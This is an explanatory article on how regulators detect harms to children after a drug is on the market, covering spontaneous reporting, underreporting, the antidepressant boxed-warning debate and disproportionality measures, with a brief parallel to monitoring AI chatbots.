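# Detecting harms to vulnerable subgroups after an AI model is deployed

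## How drug harms in children are detected, and why children are the hard case

Post-deployment surveillance is the organised search for harms once a product is in general use. For medicines, it is called pharmacovigilance, and it is needed because companies test a new drug on only hundreds or thousands of volunteers. After approval, millions of people may take it, including groups that nobody tested, such as infants or people with a second illness. Pharmacovigilance has to detect harm to any of these groups, even if the drug does little harm to everyone else.

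A subgroup is a set of patients or users who share a trait, such as age, sex, an illness or a gene, whether or not anyone has recorded that trait. Age is among the easiest traits to record, and drug regulators have looked for harms to children for decades. These harms are still hard to detect, partly because companies seldom tested drugs on children and partly because the harms are difficult to count.

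### From one report to a new label

Suppose a seven-year-old starts a new medicine and becomes aggressive within days, and the parents suspect the drug. In the United States they can report it through MedWatch, the reporting programme of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines. For a suspected reaction to a vaccine, they would use the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which the FDA runs with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. A suspicion is enough to file a report, according to FDA's *Pediatric Medical Product Safety*, though the agency needs detail about the product and the patient to judge the risk. Reports like this, which patients, relatives, clinicians or companies send in unprompted, are called spontaneous reports.

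Most reports reach the FDA through the manufacturer. In *Pediatric Drug Safety Surveillance in FDA-AERS*, de Bie, Ferrajolo and colleagues (2015) examined 106,122 reports on under-18s in the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS) from 2004 to 2011. Only 10% had come directly to the agency. Manufacturers had sent the rest, mostly as expedited reports, which are due within 15 days. A physician first raised the suspicion of harm in 32% of cases, and a consumer, such as a parent, in 25%.

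The FDA stores each event under a term from a standard medical dictionary, MedDRA, so that reports of "lashing out" and "aggression" can be counted together. In March 2026 the FDA began to merge FAERS and its other databases into one platform, the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), which also displays VAERS data and publishes reports in real time instead of quarterly. Until then the agency had handled about six million reports a year in seven databases. The European Medicines Agency has its own database, EudraVigilance, and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden maintains VigiBase, the global database of the World Health Organization (WHO).

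Incomplete reports can keep harms to children from being detected. Of the 3.7 million FAERS reports that de Bie and colleagues started from, 1.2 million lacked the patient's age, the event or both. A report without an age cannot be counted as a report about a child, even if the rest of it is clear.

A single report also proves little, since the seven-year-old might have become aggressive anyway, so assessors look for a series of similar cases. *Paediatric safety signals identified in VigiBase* (Star, Sandberg and colleagues, 2019) describes how the Uppsala centre does this. Software first ranks pairs of a drug and an event, partly by disproportionality, meaning that the event makes up a larger share of this drug's reports than of other drugs' reports. A team that includes pharmacists and physicians then goes through the list and sets aside reactions that the product information already describes,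 and cases with a likelier explanation, such as another drug taken at the same time. For the remaining pairs, experienced clinicians read every case and search the literature for evidence that supports or contradicts a link.

Whatever survives is called a signal, which is an unproven hypothesis that the drug causes the harm, strong enough to deserve investigation. The centre sends it to the countries in the WHO programme and then publishes it, with the manufacturer's reply if there is one. National regulators decide what to do. The FDA posts its own list of *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks*, and its Office of Pediatric Therapeutics coordinates safety reviews of products studied in children. An outside committee, the Pediatric Advisory Committee, gives advice when the agency asks for it. The usual last step is a change to the label, the official prescribing information.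 FDA's *Pediatric Labeling Changes* explains that this can mean a new dose for children or a warning against use at certain ages. Three of the signals from the Uppsala centre's first screening of children's reports ended in label changes.

Regulators sometimes act on very few reports. *Children and ADRs (Adverse Drug Reactions)* reports that they barred nasal decongestants for children under 12 and metoclopramide, an anti-sickness drug, for those under 16, each after a handful of described cases. The system works best when a reaction quickly follows the dose. Among the FAERS records with usable dates, nearly half concerned an event in the first week of treatment. Perhaps most reactions come early, but parents and doctors are also more likely to connect a seizure with a tablet taken the day before than to connect slow growth with a medicine the child began two years ago.

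### Why companies did not test drugs on children

Detection would depend less on such reports if companies had tested their drugs on children before sale. A 1962 US law required drug labels to reflect what trials had proved. *A New Ethical Challenge for Institutional Review Boards (IRBs)/Ethics Committees (ECs)* recounts that manufacturers responded with disclaimers stating that nobody had tested the medicine in children, and that in 1968 the paediatrician Shirkey called children "therapeutic orphans". From 1979, the FDA gave companies a choice between supporting what the label said about children with proper studies and printing the sentence "Safety and effectiveness in children have not been established."

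Thaul (2008), in *FDA's Authority to Ensure That Drugs Prescribed to Children Are Safe*, a report for the US Congress, put the share of drugs that had never been tested in children at 65 to 80%, depending on which drugs are counted. The report also explains why companies often did not run these trials. The children's market for any one drug is usually small. Young children cannot swallow tablets, so the company may have to develop a liquid. Many parents do not want their child in an experiment, and if a trial injures a child, the company may owe lifetime compensation, which is hard to estimate in advance.

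Ill children need treatment even when no drug has been approved for them, so a doctor may prescribe one off-label, meaning for an age group, condition, dose or route that the regulator has not approved. This is legal and often sensible. Rutgers' *Office-based doctors are ordering medications off-label for children at increasing rates* gives the example of drugs approved for vomiting from chemotherapy, which also work well for children vomiting from a virus. Many other drugs have no such evidence in children, and the doctor has to estimate from their effects in adults whether they will help and how much to give.

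The estimate can go badly wrong, because a child's body does not handle a drug as a smaller adult's would. The classic case is the antibiotic chloramphenicol. *Potentially Hazardous Drugs in the Paediatric ICU* (Beckers, Verbruggen and colleagues, 2026) explains the mechanism. An adult's liver inactivates the drug with an enzyme called UDP-glucuronyltransferase, and the kidneys then excrete the product. Newborns have little of the enzyme, and their kidneys also clear the drug slowly, so it builds up with each dose. Two to nine days into treatment, an affected baby's abdomen swells, breathing falters and the skin turns ash-grey. Up to 40% of babies with this "grey baby syndrome" die. The first case report appeared 12 years after the drug's discovery.

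Scaling an adult dose by body weight can give a child too much or too little of a drug. About 70% of a newborn's body is water, against less than 50% of an adolescent's, so the same dose per kilogram of a water-soluble drug produces a lower concentration in the newborn's blood. The kidneys' filtering reaches adult levels within three to five months, but their other functions mature much later in childhood. Thaul gives examples of both kinds of error. Children under five need higher doses of the epilepsy drug gabapentin than adults, and babies under three months need lower doses of the reflux drug famotidine. Adolescents need higher doses of fluvoxamine, a drug for obsessive compulsive disorder, than adults, and girls aged 8 to 11 need lower doses.

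Some harms have no adult counterpart. Thaul lists atomoxetine, for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, and the antidepressant fluoxetine among drugs that affect growth and development, effects that no trial in grown adults could have revealed. The youngest patients also cannot describe what they feel, so a reaction that an adult would mention may go unsuspected in a baby. *Safety of Proton Pump Inhibitor in Paediatrics*, a study of EudraVigilance reports on a class of stomach-acid drugs, raises this point about its own data.

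### What the laws changed

Congress first rewarded companies for studying drugs in children and later allowed the FDA to require it. Under the Best Pharmaceuticals for Children Act (BPCA) of 2002, which renewed a scheme from 1997, the FDA can ask a company in writing to study a drug in children. A company that completes the studies gets six more months without competition from generic copies. The Pediatric Research Equity Act (PREA) of 2003 gave the FDA the legal authority to require studies. The agency had issued such a requirement on its own in 1998, but a federal court struck it down in 2002 because the agency lacked that authority. PREA's requirement covers only the condition for which the company is developing the drug in adults, and it exempted drugs for rare diseases, as *Reflections on the regulatory field covering the development of paediatric medicinal products* explains. A 2017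 amendment narrowed the exemption for certain cancer drugs.

Under the EU's Paediatric Regulation of 2006, a company agrees a paediatric investigation plan with the European Medicines Agency, setting out how it will study a medicine in children. By 2020, companies had agreed over 1,000 plans, and the number of clinical trials that included children had risen by almost half, according to *Effects of the Off-Label Drug Prescription in the Paediatric Population in Spain* (Lizano-Díez, Aldalur-Uranga and colleagues, 2021).

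The laws did add to what is known about drugs in children. Before 1997, more than 80% of approved drugs in the United States had no labelling specific to children. The FDA's *Historic milestone* (2022) marked the thousandth product with new information on use in children. In 2024, the FDA added such information for another 51 drugs and 25 biologics (medicines made from living material).

However, this knowledge comes late. In *Pediatric studies and labeling additions required by the U.S. FDA*, McGonigle, Naci and colleagues (2025) followed new drugs that the FDA approved from 2011 to 2023 and for which PREA required pediatric studies. Of the 222 studies due by the end of 2024, companies finished 24.3% by the original deadline. Ten years after approval, companies should have finished 92% of the studies but had finished 59.5%. By then, only about half of the drugs had any results from these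 studies on their labels.

Drug labels took an average of 5.7 years to change when a study led to approval for children, and 8.3 years when it found that the drug did not help children or was not safe for them. In the meantime, doctors could keep prescribing the drug off-label with no warning. The reasons for the delays are not in the public records. Of the studies, 79% enrolled adolescents but only 18% enrolled newborns, whose bodies differ most from an adult's.

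Off-label prescribing to children is still common. *Off‑label and unapproved pediatric drug utilization* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2024), which gives the broadest recent estimate, pooled 45 studies of children in hospital and found that 46% of prescriptions were off-label and another 18% were for medicines with no licence. Figures from single studies ranged from about 10% to 87%, and some of the studies date from the 1990s. The estimate does not cover children outside hospital. Rutgers reported that among children's visits to US doctors' offices at which the doctor ordered a drug, the share with an off-label order rose from 42% in 2006 to 47% in 2015, and that for newborns it was 83% over the whole period.

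In Spain, Lizano-Díez and colleagues found an off-label prescribing rate of only about 7% in primary care. They counted a prescription as off-label only if the drug lacked approval for the child's age, and left out unapproved conditions and doses, which partly explains the low figure. The overall rate hardly changed between 2005 and 2020, but for babies under one it rose from 4% to 17%. More than 70% of the off-label prescriptions were for ingredients that had been on sale for decades, such as ibuprofen and paracetamol, and a law aimed mainly at new products does little about those.

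### What small trials and large totals miss

Even a completed trial in children can miss a serious harm, because few children are available to take part and the trials tend to be small. If a harm affects each patient with probability p, the chance that none of the n patients in a trial suffers it is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n. By this "rule of three", when none of n patients suffers the harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. A trial of 100 children with no cases is therefore compatible with a harm that affects 3 in every 100. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a harm that affects 1 in 1,000 children, a company would have to enrol about 3,000 of them.

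After approval, the number of patients is no longer the main problem, but other information is missing. Databases of spontaneous reports don't record the denominator, which is the number of people exposed, in total or in a subgroup. Ten reports of liver failure suggest a much higher risk if a thousand children took the drug than if ten million did. The EudraVigilance study of stomach-acid drugs could not give a rate for any reaction because nobody could supply the number of children who had taken them. Active surveillance avoids this problem by counting harms in health records that cover everyone exposed.

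The other gap is the background rate, meaning how often the harm happens in similar people who did not use the product. One study that Beckers and colleagues cite found that over 80% of children with Reye's syndrome, a rare and often fatal illness of the liver and brain, had taken aspirin in the three weeks before. That figure alone doesn't show that aspirin raised the risk, because aspirin was then a common treatment for fever, and many feverish children who didn't develop the syndrome had taken it too. Researchers also needed to know how often the syndrome occurred in children who had the same infections but took no aspirin. Epidemiological studies found an association, and as doctors and parents gave children less aspirin from the 1980s on, cases fell in the United States, Britain and Ireland.

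An analyst who has a denominator and a background rate can still miss the harm by looking only at the total. Suppose a drug has a million users, and the background rate of a harm is 1 in 10,000. The drug does not change that rate for 99% of users but raises it tenfold, to 10 in 10,000, for the other 1%.

| | Users | Cases expected without the drug | Cases with the drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup | 10,000 | 1 | 10 |
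| Everyone else | 990,000 | 99 | 99 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 100 | 109 |

The overall rate rises 9%, from 1 to 1.09 per 10,000. Among a million users, that means 109 cases instead of the expected 100. Counts of rare events vary by chance by roughly the square root of the expected number, so a total expected to be 100 will often fall anywhere between 90 and 110. The drug would need about five million users before the excess reached twice the chance variation, and even then the analyst would have to know the background rate almost exactly. The same harm is obvious within the subgroup, where there are ten cases instead of the expected one. A count that high would occur by chance about once in nine million times. But analysts can make this comparison only if someone has recorded which users and which cases belong to the subgroup.

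Most cases are never reported, although all of this assumes that they are. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries in which researchers had searched intensively for drug reactions and then checked how many had reached the official reporting system. In the median study, 94% had not, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%. For specific serious reactions to specific drugs, the median was still 85%. Today's figure may be lower, since the review is twenty years old and listed internet reporting and direct reporting by patients as remedies that still needed evaluation. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) examined the causes and still described under-reporting as a major limitation of voluntary systems.

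If 94% of cases go unreported, the imaginary drug's 109 cases produce only six or seven reports. If each case is equally likely to be reported, there is about a 54% chance that none of the subgroup's ten cases reaches the database.

There is no comparable pooled figure for children, but there are reasons to expect worse underreporting. *Quality of Active versus Spontaneous Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* mentions lack of time, not knowing how to report, and indifference among health professionals, which would affect patients of any age. The EudraVigilance study adds that doctors who prescribed a drug off-label may not report a reaction because they fear legal trouble. *Spontaneous Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in a Pediatric Population* examined one hospital's reports from 2010 to 2020 and found that reactions in newborns, infants and toddlers were more serious than those in older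 children, and less often already listed on the product label. The youngest children may in fact have more serious and unusual reactions, but staff may also report a baby's reaction only when it is too serious to overlook. The hospital's 103 reports cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Underreporting is a bigger problem when it differs between groups than when it is the same for everyone. If a reaction is twice as common in children as in adults, but each case in a child is half as likely to be reported, both groups will have the same number of reports per user, and the data won't show the extra danger to children.

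The same question arises for AI products, especially chatbots. Companies release them to very large numbers of people at once, including children and people with mental illness, and may not have tested them on those groups beforehand. A serious harm can be too rare to show up in the average. AI products differ from medicines in many ways, and it is unclear how far drug regulators' methods would work for them.

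## Antidepressants and suicidal thoughts in minors

In the early 2000s, drug regulators had to decide whether antidepressants were making some children suicidal. Depression itself can cause suicidal thoughts, so regulators could not tell from any single case whether the drug was responsible.

### From off-label use to the first alarm

Doctors seldom gave children the older tricyclic antidepressants, which were toxic and had done no better than placebo in nine small trials of depressed young people. According to *Duty to Warn* (2020), this changed in the late 1990s. Newer drugs, mainly selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors (SSRIs) such as fluoxetine (Prozac) and paroxetine (Paxil in the United States, Seroxat in Britain), were less toxic, and several published trials reported that they were safe and effective in depressed children. Prescribing to young people grew quickly. All SSRI prescriptions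 for depressed children were off-label until the FDA approved fluoxetine for them in January 2003.

One of those trials, known as Study 329, compared paroxetine, a tricyclic and placebo in 275 adolescents. The 2001 article on the trial concluded that paroxetine was safe and effective at ages 12 to 18. Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil "Study 329" earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* (2025) describes what followed. In 2012 the manufacturer, GlaxoSmithKline, agreed to pay $3 billion to settle civil and criminal charges. The charges included unlawful promotion of the drug for adolescents and an allegation that the company had helped prepare a misleading article about the trial. In 2015, independent researchers reanalysed the trial and found the drug "ineffective and unsafe" for this age group. Gizmodo reported that they also found a clinically significant increase in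 suicidal thoughts and acts. The journal added an expression of concern to the article only in September 2025, three weeks after a lawyer sued the journal's owner and publisher to force a retraction. A judge later dismissed the suit.

Doctors who relied on the 2001 article had little reason to suspect any of this. Regulators, who could see trial data that doctors could not, raised the alarm. Companies had tested several antidepressants in children under the 1997 law that rewarded paediatric studies, and had sent the results to the FDA. When FDA staff reviewed the paroxetine trials, they noticed that some events recorded as "emotional lability", a vague term for unstable mood, appeared to be suicidal thoughts or behaviour.

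In October 2002 the BBC programme *Panorama* broadcast a documentary about paroxetine, self-harm and withdrawal symptoms. About 4.5 million people watched it, and a second documentary followed in May 2003. *A Tragic Unintended Consequence* (Khan, Arora and Prasad, 2026) credits these programmes with prompting the FDA to ask for the trial data.

Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) acted first. In June 2003, after seeing the manufacturer's unpublished trials of paroxetine, it told doctors not to use the drug for depression in under-18s. By December it had reviewed company trials of the other SSRIs and concluded that fluoxetine was the only one whose benefits outweighed its risks in depressed children. In the United States, the manufacturer of venlafaxine, a related antidepressant, warned doctors in August 2003 about hostility and suicidal thoughts in its paediatric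 trials. The FDA issued a public advisory in October.

### Why reports of suicidal patients could not settle it

In 1990, more than ten years before the warnings of 2004, psychiatrists described six adults who had become preoccupied with suicide after starting fluoxetine. Most researchers rejected the idea that the drug was to blame, because depression seemed a simpler explanation. Spontaneous reports linking SSRIs to suicidal behaviour rose in both the United States and Britain before the warnings, according to *Selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors and suicidality in children and young adults*. However, the regulators based the warnings on randomised trials.

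Confounding by indication kept the reports from showing whether antidepressants cause suicidal thoughts. It happens when the condition that leads a doctor to prescribe a drug also causes the suspected harm. Patients who take antidepressants have more suicidal thoughts than people who don't, but most of them take the drugs for depression, so this would be true even if the drugs had no effect. Differences in severity add to the confounding. As Dawson and Pies (2026) explain in *What Do Patient-Level Studies Tell Us About Antidepressants and Suicide Risk?*, a higher suicide rate among treated patients may only mean that doctors gave the drugs to the sickest.

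Disproportionality does not solve this problem, because suicidal thoughts will make up a larger share of reports about an antidepressant than about an asthma inhaler, whether or not the antidepressant causes any. Comparing one antidepressant with another is fairer, but it cannot reveal a harm shared by the whole class. A sudden rise in reports is also hard to interpret, since a television documentary can lead parents and doctors to report cases they otherwise would not have.

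Clinicians could hardly have noticed the increase in risk that the FDA later found in trials. About 4% of the children on an antidepressant had suicidal thoughts or behaviour, against about 2% of those on placebo. Among a hundred treated children, there would be about four cases, and about two of them would have happened without the drug. A doctor could not tell from the details of each case which ones the drug had caused, and four suicidal patients among a hundred depressed teenagers would not have surprised a psychiatrist. Doctors can notice a rare and distinctive reaction, such as grey baby syndrome, after a few cases, but they need a control group to detect a modest rise in a common problem. Anyone investigating suicidal thoughts among depressed teenagers who use chatbots faces the same difficulty.

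A randomised trial provides the control group by assigning children to the drug or a placebo at random. Each group should then contain about as many children who would have become suicidal anyway, so any difference beyond chance is an effect of the drug. The companies already had such trials, but no single trial was big enough. *Antidepressants and Suicide Risk* notes that individual trials rarely include enough patients with suicidal acts to test for an effect, especially as they usually exclude anyone who is acutely suicidal. With 100 children in each group and true rates of 4% on the drug and 2% on placebo, chance alone would give the placebo group at least as many cases as the drug group in about a quarter of trials.

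### The FDA's pooled analysis

The FDA therefore combined the trials. Its analysts Tarek Hammad, Thomas Laughren and Judith Racoosin published the analysis in 2006, in *Suicidality in Pediatric Patients Treated With Antidepressant Drugs*. It covered 24 short trials of nine antidepressants, with more than 4,400 patients. Most of the trials were for depression, and the rest were for other conditions such as obsessive compulsive disorder. All but one of the 24 came from the drugs' manufacturers.

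None of the companies had designed these trials to measure suicidal behaviour. Investigators had recorded events under general terms, so a suicide attempt might be labelled "emotional lability" in one trial and "suicide attempt" in another, and some records of injuries did not state the intent. The FDA asked the companies to search their records for every possibly relevant event. It then had outside experts, assembled by Columbia University, read the case descriptions and sort them into categories such as suicide attempt, suicidal thoughts, self-injury without suicidal intent, and accident. The experts did not know which children had taken the drug. If they had known that a child was on paroxetine, they might have been more likely to classify an ambiguous event as suicidal.

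Across all the drugs and conditions, the risk of suicidal thoughts or behaviour was 1.95 times as high with an antidepressant as with placebo. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true values reasonably compatible with the data, was 1.28 to 2.98. For SSRIs in the depression trials alone, the ratio was 1.66, with an interval of 1.02 to 2.68. Nobody in the trials died by suicide.

The data before the FDA's advisers in 2004 were statistically significant, although Khan and colleagues wrote that they were not. Stone, Mosholder and Hammad (2026) point out in *In Defense of the Boxed Warning* that the confidence interval started at 1.28, which excludes 1, the value that would mean no effect. In a reply also published by the Cato Institute, the warning's critics note that for six individual drugs, including fluoxetine and paroxetine, the interval for suicidal behaviour included 1, though paroxetine's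 was borderline. They add that bupropion carries the warning although the analysis found no cases of suicidal thoughts in its trials. But the individual drugs had few patients and few cases, so their results would often miss significance even if every drug doubled the risk. The pooled result is good evidence that the class as a whole carries a risk but much weaker evidence about any one drug, and the case for including bupropion depends on its similarity to the others.

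Dawson and Pies also object that the analysis counted thoughts and attempts together. Most people who think about suicide never attempt it, so a doubling of the combined measure need not mean a doubling of attempts or deaths. The trials provided almost no evidence about deaths. If about 2,200 of the children took a drug, then by the rule of three their true suicide rate could be as high as about 1.4 per 1,000 over those few weeks. The drugs could therefore have raised the number of deaths, lowered it or left it unchanged. The trials also excluded acutely suicidal patients, the children for whom treatment might matter most.

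### The boxed warning and its extension by age

On 15 October 2004 the FDA ordered manufacturers to add a boxed warning, the most prominent kind on a US drug label, to every antidepressant. The warning became a permanent requirement in January 2005. According to *Suicide in pediatrics*, the agency also recommended monitoring patients with weekly visits for the first four weeks of treatment, visits every two weeks for the next four, and another visit at 12 weeks.

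According to Stone and colleagues, the boxed warning was meant to alert doctors that the drug itself may be causing a teenager's suicidal thoughts. Without it, a doctor whose patient becomes suicidal soon after starting the drug would naturally conclude that the depression is getting worse and the dose is too low. The doctor might then raise the dose, which could add to the harm.

The FDA next asked whether the risk stopped at 18. It requested the companies' trials in adults, and in December 2006 its advisers reviewed 295 of them, with 77,000 patients. Scientific American's *Risks and Benefits Collide in Expanded Suicide Warning for Antidepressants* reported the result for ages 18 to 24: five additional cases of suicidal thoughts or behaviour per thousand patients, twice the rate with placebo. In May 2007 the agency extended the warning to young adults up to 24. US drug labels give the pattern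 across all ages:

| Age | Cases of suicidal thoughts or behaviour per 1,000 patients on an antidepressant, compared with placebo |
|---|---|
| Under 18 | 14 more |
| 18 to 24 | 5 more |
| 25 to 64 | 1 fewer |
| 65 and over | 6 fewer |

The full adult analysis, which Stone and other FDA staff published in 2009, covered 372 trials and 99,231 adults. Among adults under 25, the odds of suicidal behaviour were 2.3 times as high with the drug. For suicidal thoughts and behaviour combined, the ratio was 1.62, with a confidence interval (0.97 to 2.71) that just included 1. On its own, the evidence from this age group was weaker than the evidence from children. The stronger evidence was that the ratio fell steadily with each year of age, a trend very unlikely to be due to chance. Pooling adults of all ages would have shown no increase, because the benefit to older patients more than cancelled the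 harm to younger ones.

The FDA could find this pattern because every trial had recorded each patient's age. It also had the legal power to demand the companies' unpublished trials. Outsiders still cannot check the work. Khan and colleagues say in their reply that Khan asked Stone for the companies' data and that Stone refused because they were confidential.

### Whether the warning did harm of its own

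A warning can reduce the use of a drug among people it would have helped. The best-known evidence that this happened with antidepressants comes from *Changes in Antidepressant Use by Young People and Suicidal Behavior* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2014), an interrupted time series study of records from 11 US health plans. In this kind of study, the analyst extends the trend from the years before a policy into the years after it, and treats the gap between that trend and the actual figures as the policy's effect. By the second year after the warnings, antidepressant use among adolescents was about 31% below the trend, and a proxy for suicide attempts was about 22% above it. Completed suicides had not changed.

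Christine Lu and Stephen Soumerai, a co-author of that study, later examined suicide deaths over a longer period and reported increases among adolescents and young adults. NAMI (2022), a mental health charity that interviewed them, called this the first long-term study of suicide deaths after the warnings. In *Intended and Unintended Outcomes After FDA Pediatric Antidepressant Warnings*, Soumerai, Koppel, Naci and colleagues (2024) reviewed the whole literature and found 34 studies, 11 of which met their standards for research design. The Hospitalist reported that in these 11 studies, visits to doctors for depression fell by 20 to 40% and antidepressant use by 20 to 50%. Suicide deaths and the stand-in for attempts rose after that. Khan and colleagues estimated 2,365 excess deaths among children and 3,593 among young adults.

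Lu and colleagues measured suicide attempts indirectly, which is a weak point. Insurance records often don't show whether an injury was deliberate, so they counted a category of diagnoses that often reflects a suicide attempt but also includes accidents and leaves out many attempts. Stone and colleagues call such measures unvalidated, meaning nobody had shown that they rise and fall with real attempts.

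Suicide deaths are a better measure, but their timing fits poorly with the theory that fewer prescriptions led to more suicides. Stone and colleagues report that prescribing to young people fell by 20% between early 2005 and the end of 2007. Yet the suicide rate in 2007 was 46% lower than in 2004 among girls aged 10 to 14, and 29% lower among boys of that age. Prescribing was back at its 2004 level by 2011. The steep rise in girls' suicides began in 2013 and 2014, when more young people were taking antidepressants than before the warning.

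The 46% figure overstates the fall. Stone and colleagues use 2004 as their baseline, but their table shows that the rate among young girls was unusually high that year, about 75% above 2003. Compared with 2003, the girls' rate in 2007 was only about 5% lower. A time-series analysis is just as sensitive to the choice of baseline period, and suicides at ages 10 to 14 are few enough that one year can change the trend. Still, the table shows no increase from either 2003 or 2004 to 2007 among boys or girls aged 10 to 19, and any harm from the warning should have been greatest in those years.

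Khan and colleagues answer that a label takes effect slowly, because pharmacies keep selling old stock for months or years, and that the early fall in suicides may have continued an older decline. The first point only weakly supports their case because, in their account, the warning caused deaths by discouraging prescriptions, and prescriptions fell immediately. An older decline could have hidden some extra deaths in those years, but it cannot explain why suicides rose so sharply after prescribing had recovered.

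It is also uncertain how much of the fall in prescribing the FDA caused. Prescribing fell in 2005 in every age group up to 54, although the warning then covered only minors. Several big brands were losing their patents, and manufacturers cut promotional spending by about $800 million, or 35%, between 2004 and 2006. News coverage also had an effect. *A 10-Year Analysis of the Effects of Media Coverage of Regulatory Warnings* followed SSRI use in Britain and the Netherlands from 2000 to 2010 and found that dips coincided with periods of intense coverage. The dips were larger among children and young adults, but they were temporary, and overall use doubled over the decade.

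Both sides cite evidence from Europe. European labels tell doctors not to use most of these drugs in under-18s, which is stricter than the US warning, but suicide rates among Europeans aged 15 to 19 fell from 2011 to 2022. Stone and colleagues see this as evidence against the idea that warnings cause suicides. Khan and colleagues reply that the European text appears among the ordinary precautions rather than in a box, and that prescribing to young people kept rising in Europe. In Britain, for example, it rose from 0.7% to 1.1% of under-20s between 2005 and 2012. Europe and the US differ in so many other ways that the comparison cannot settle whether warnings cause suicides.

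Even a lasting fall in prescribing might not have caused many deaths. Stone and colleagues note that fewer than a third of people who die by suicide used a mental health service in their last year, and that antidepressants help children less than adults. But Dawson and Pies reviewed 13 studies that followed individual patients and found an overall protective effect in adults and no increase in suicide deaths among the young. Some of these studies are observational, so confounding by indication can distort their results. Still, they suggest that a short-term rise in suicidal thoughts need not lead to more deaths, and that untreated children may miss out on some benefit.

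Randomised trials provide strong evidence that antidepressants cause suicidal thoughts or behaviour in a small share of young patients. The evidence that the boxed warning caused thousands of deaths is weak. The warnings and the publicity around them more likely reduced care for depressed young people for some years, and the records don't show how much harm that did.

### The argument in 2025 and 2026

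Much of the current debate is between people defending their own earlier work. Soumerai co-wrote Lu's studies, and Stone, Mosholder and Hammad all analysed antidepressant data at the FDA. Other researchers have joined both sides. *Antidepressant Prescribing and Suicide/Self-Harm by Young Australians* (Whitely, Raven and Jureidini, 2020) argued that opponents of the warning had cited population-level studies misleadingly. In 2025 Mad in America, a website critical of psychiatry, made a similar complaint about reliance on the 2024 review and cited a Cochrane meta-analysis that found a small but statistically significant increase in suicide attempts among children and adolescents on SSRIs.

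Khan and colleagues want the FDA to move the warning from the box to the label's ordinary precautions section. They argue that the boxed warning frightens families and exposes doctors to lawsuits. In their reply, they concede that a causal link with suicide rates is hard to establish, and say the only way to find out is to remove the box and see what happens. Stone and colleagues object that doctors and lawyers would still know about the risk, and that nobody has published evidence that a warning carries less weight outside a box.

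Politics has made the question harder to discuss calmly. WBUR's *RFK Jr. is pushing to wean Americans off SSRIs* (2026) reported that the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., says doctors overprescribe SSRIs. Dawson and Pies note that he wrongly told Congress that the boxed warning on antidepressants also covers homicidal behaviour. In October 2026, Britain's MHRA announced a more prominent, boxed warning about suicidal thoughts for the leaflets in antidepressant packs and said it expected manufacturers to add a patient card. Its chief safety officer said the aim is "not to discourage use".

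Regulators can check whether a warning has that side effect, but they need to plan the check in advance. The FDA wanted doctors to watch young patients more closely, but only one of the studies that Soumerai and colleagues reviewed measured whether they did, and it found no increase in monitoring. Researchers have estimated the other effects years later from insurance claims and death records, and have had to argue about proxies and baselines that the agency could have chosen beforehand. Lu, Penfold and colleagues proposed a quicker approach in *Near Real-Time Surveillance for Consequences of Health Policies Using Sequential Analysis* (2018), which is to monitor a policy's effects as the data arrive. For a warning about one age group, that means counting prescriptions, visits, suicide attempts and deaths separately for that group, starting before the warning appears.

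## Screening the world's side-effect reports for signals in children

The FDA found out whether antidepressants make some children suicidal by combining 24 trials in young people. Most medicines have few such trials, so the first evidence that one harms children often comes from spontaneous reports. In September 2014 the Uppsala Monitoring Centre searched the reports on under-18s in VigiBase, the WHO's global database, for harms that nobody had yet described. There were too many reports to read, so the centre used statistics to choose which ones its experts should review.

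### Measuring disproportionality

Analysts don't know how many people took a drug, so they compare its reports with those about other drugs. Suppose a database holds 10,000 reports on children, and 200 of them are about one drug. The analyst checks whether seizures appear in a larger share of those 200 reports than of the other 9,800.

| Reports on children | Seizure | Other events only | Total |
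|---|---|---|---|
| The drug | 8 | 192 | 200 |
| All other drugs | 100 | 9,700 | 9,800 |
| Total | 108 | 9,892 | 10,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) divides an event's share of the drug's reports by its share of the other drugs' reports. Seizures appear in 4% of the drug's reports (8 of 200) and about 1% of the others' (100 of 9,800), so the PRR is 3.9. The reporting odds ratio (ROR) uses odds instead of shares, here 8 to 192 for the drug and 100 to 9,700 for the others, which gives 4.0. The two measures nearly agree when the event makes up a small share of reports.

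The Information Component (IC) compares the number of reports observed, O, with the number expected, E. Seizures appear in 108 of all 10,000 reports, so if the drug had nothing to do with them, about 200 × 108/10,000 = 2.16 of its reports should mention one. The formula is

IC = log₂[(O + ½) / (E + ½)]

which here is log₂(8.5/2.66), or about 1.7. An IC of 0 means as many reports as expected, 1 means about twice as many, and 2 means about four times as many. The European Medicines Agency uses the ROR and the Uppsala centre uses the IC, according to *Leveraging the Variability of Pharmacovigilance Disproportionality Analyses to Improve Signal Detection Performances*.

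The added halves in the IC are a form of shrinkage, which pulls the ratio towards 1. They affect small counts much more than large ones, which is sensible because a single report could easily be a coincidence or a coding mistake. If a database has one report of a pair and the expected count is 0.01, the raw ratio is 100, but after shrinkage it is 1.5/0.51, or about 3. With 100 reports and 1 expected, the raw ratio is also 100, but shrinkage only lowers it to 67.

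*A real-world investigation of drug-induced hyperglycemia and diabetes mellitus in pediatric populations* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) shows what can happen without shrinkage. Its RORs were calculated from half a million FAERS reports on children. For canagliflozin, a diabetes drug, and ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, the ROR was 676, based on 17 reports. The paper's figures imply that the drug had only about 50 reports in total and that about 0.04 reports of ketoacidosis would have been expected. The ratio of observed to expected reports was therefore above 400, and shrinkage would have cut it to about 32. The link is well known, and the drug's label lists ketoacidosis, but the ROR of 676 mostly reflects how few reports there are on children who take this drug.

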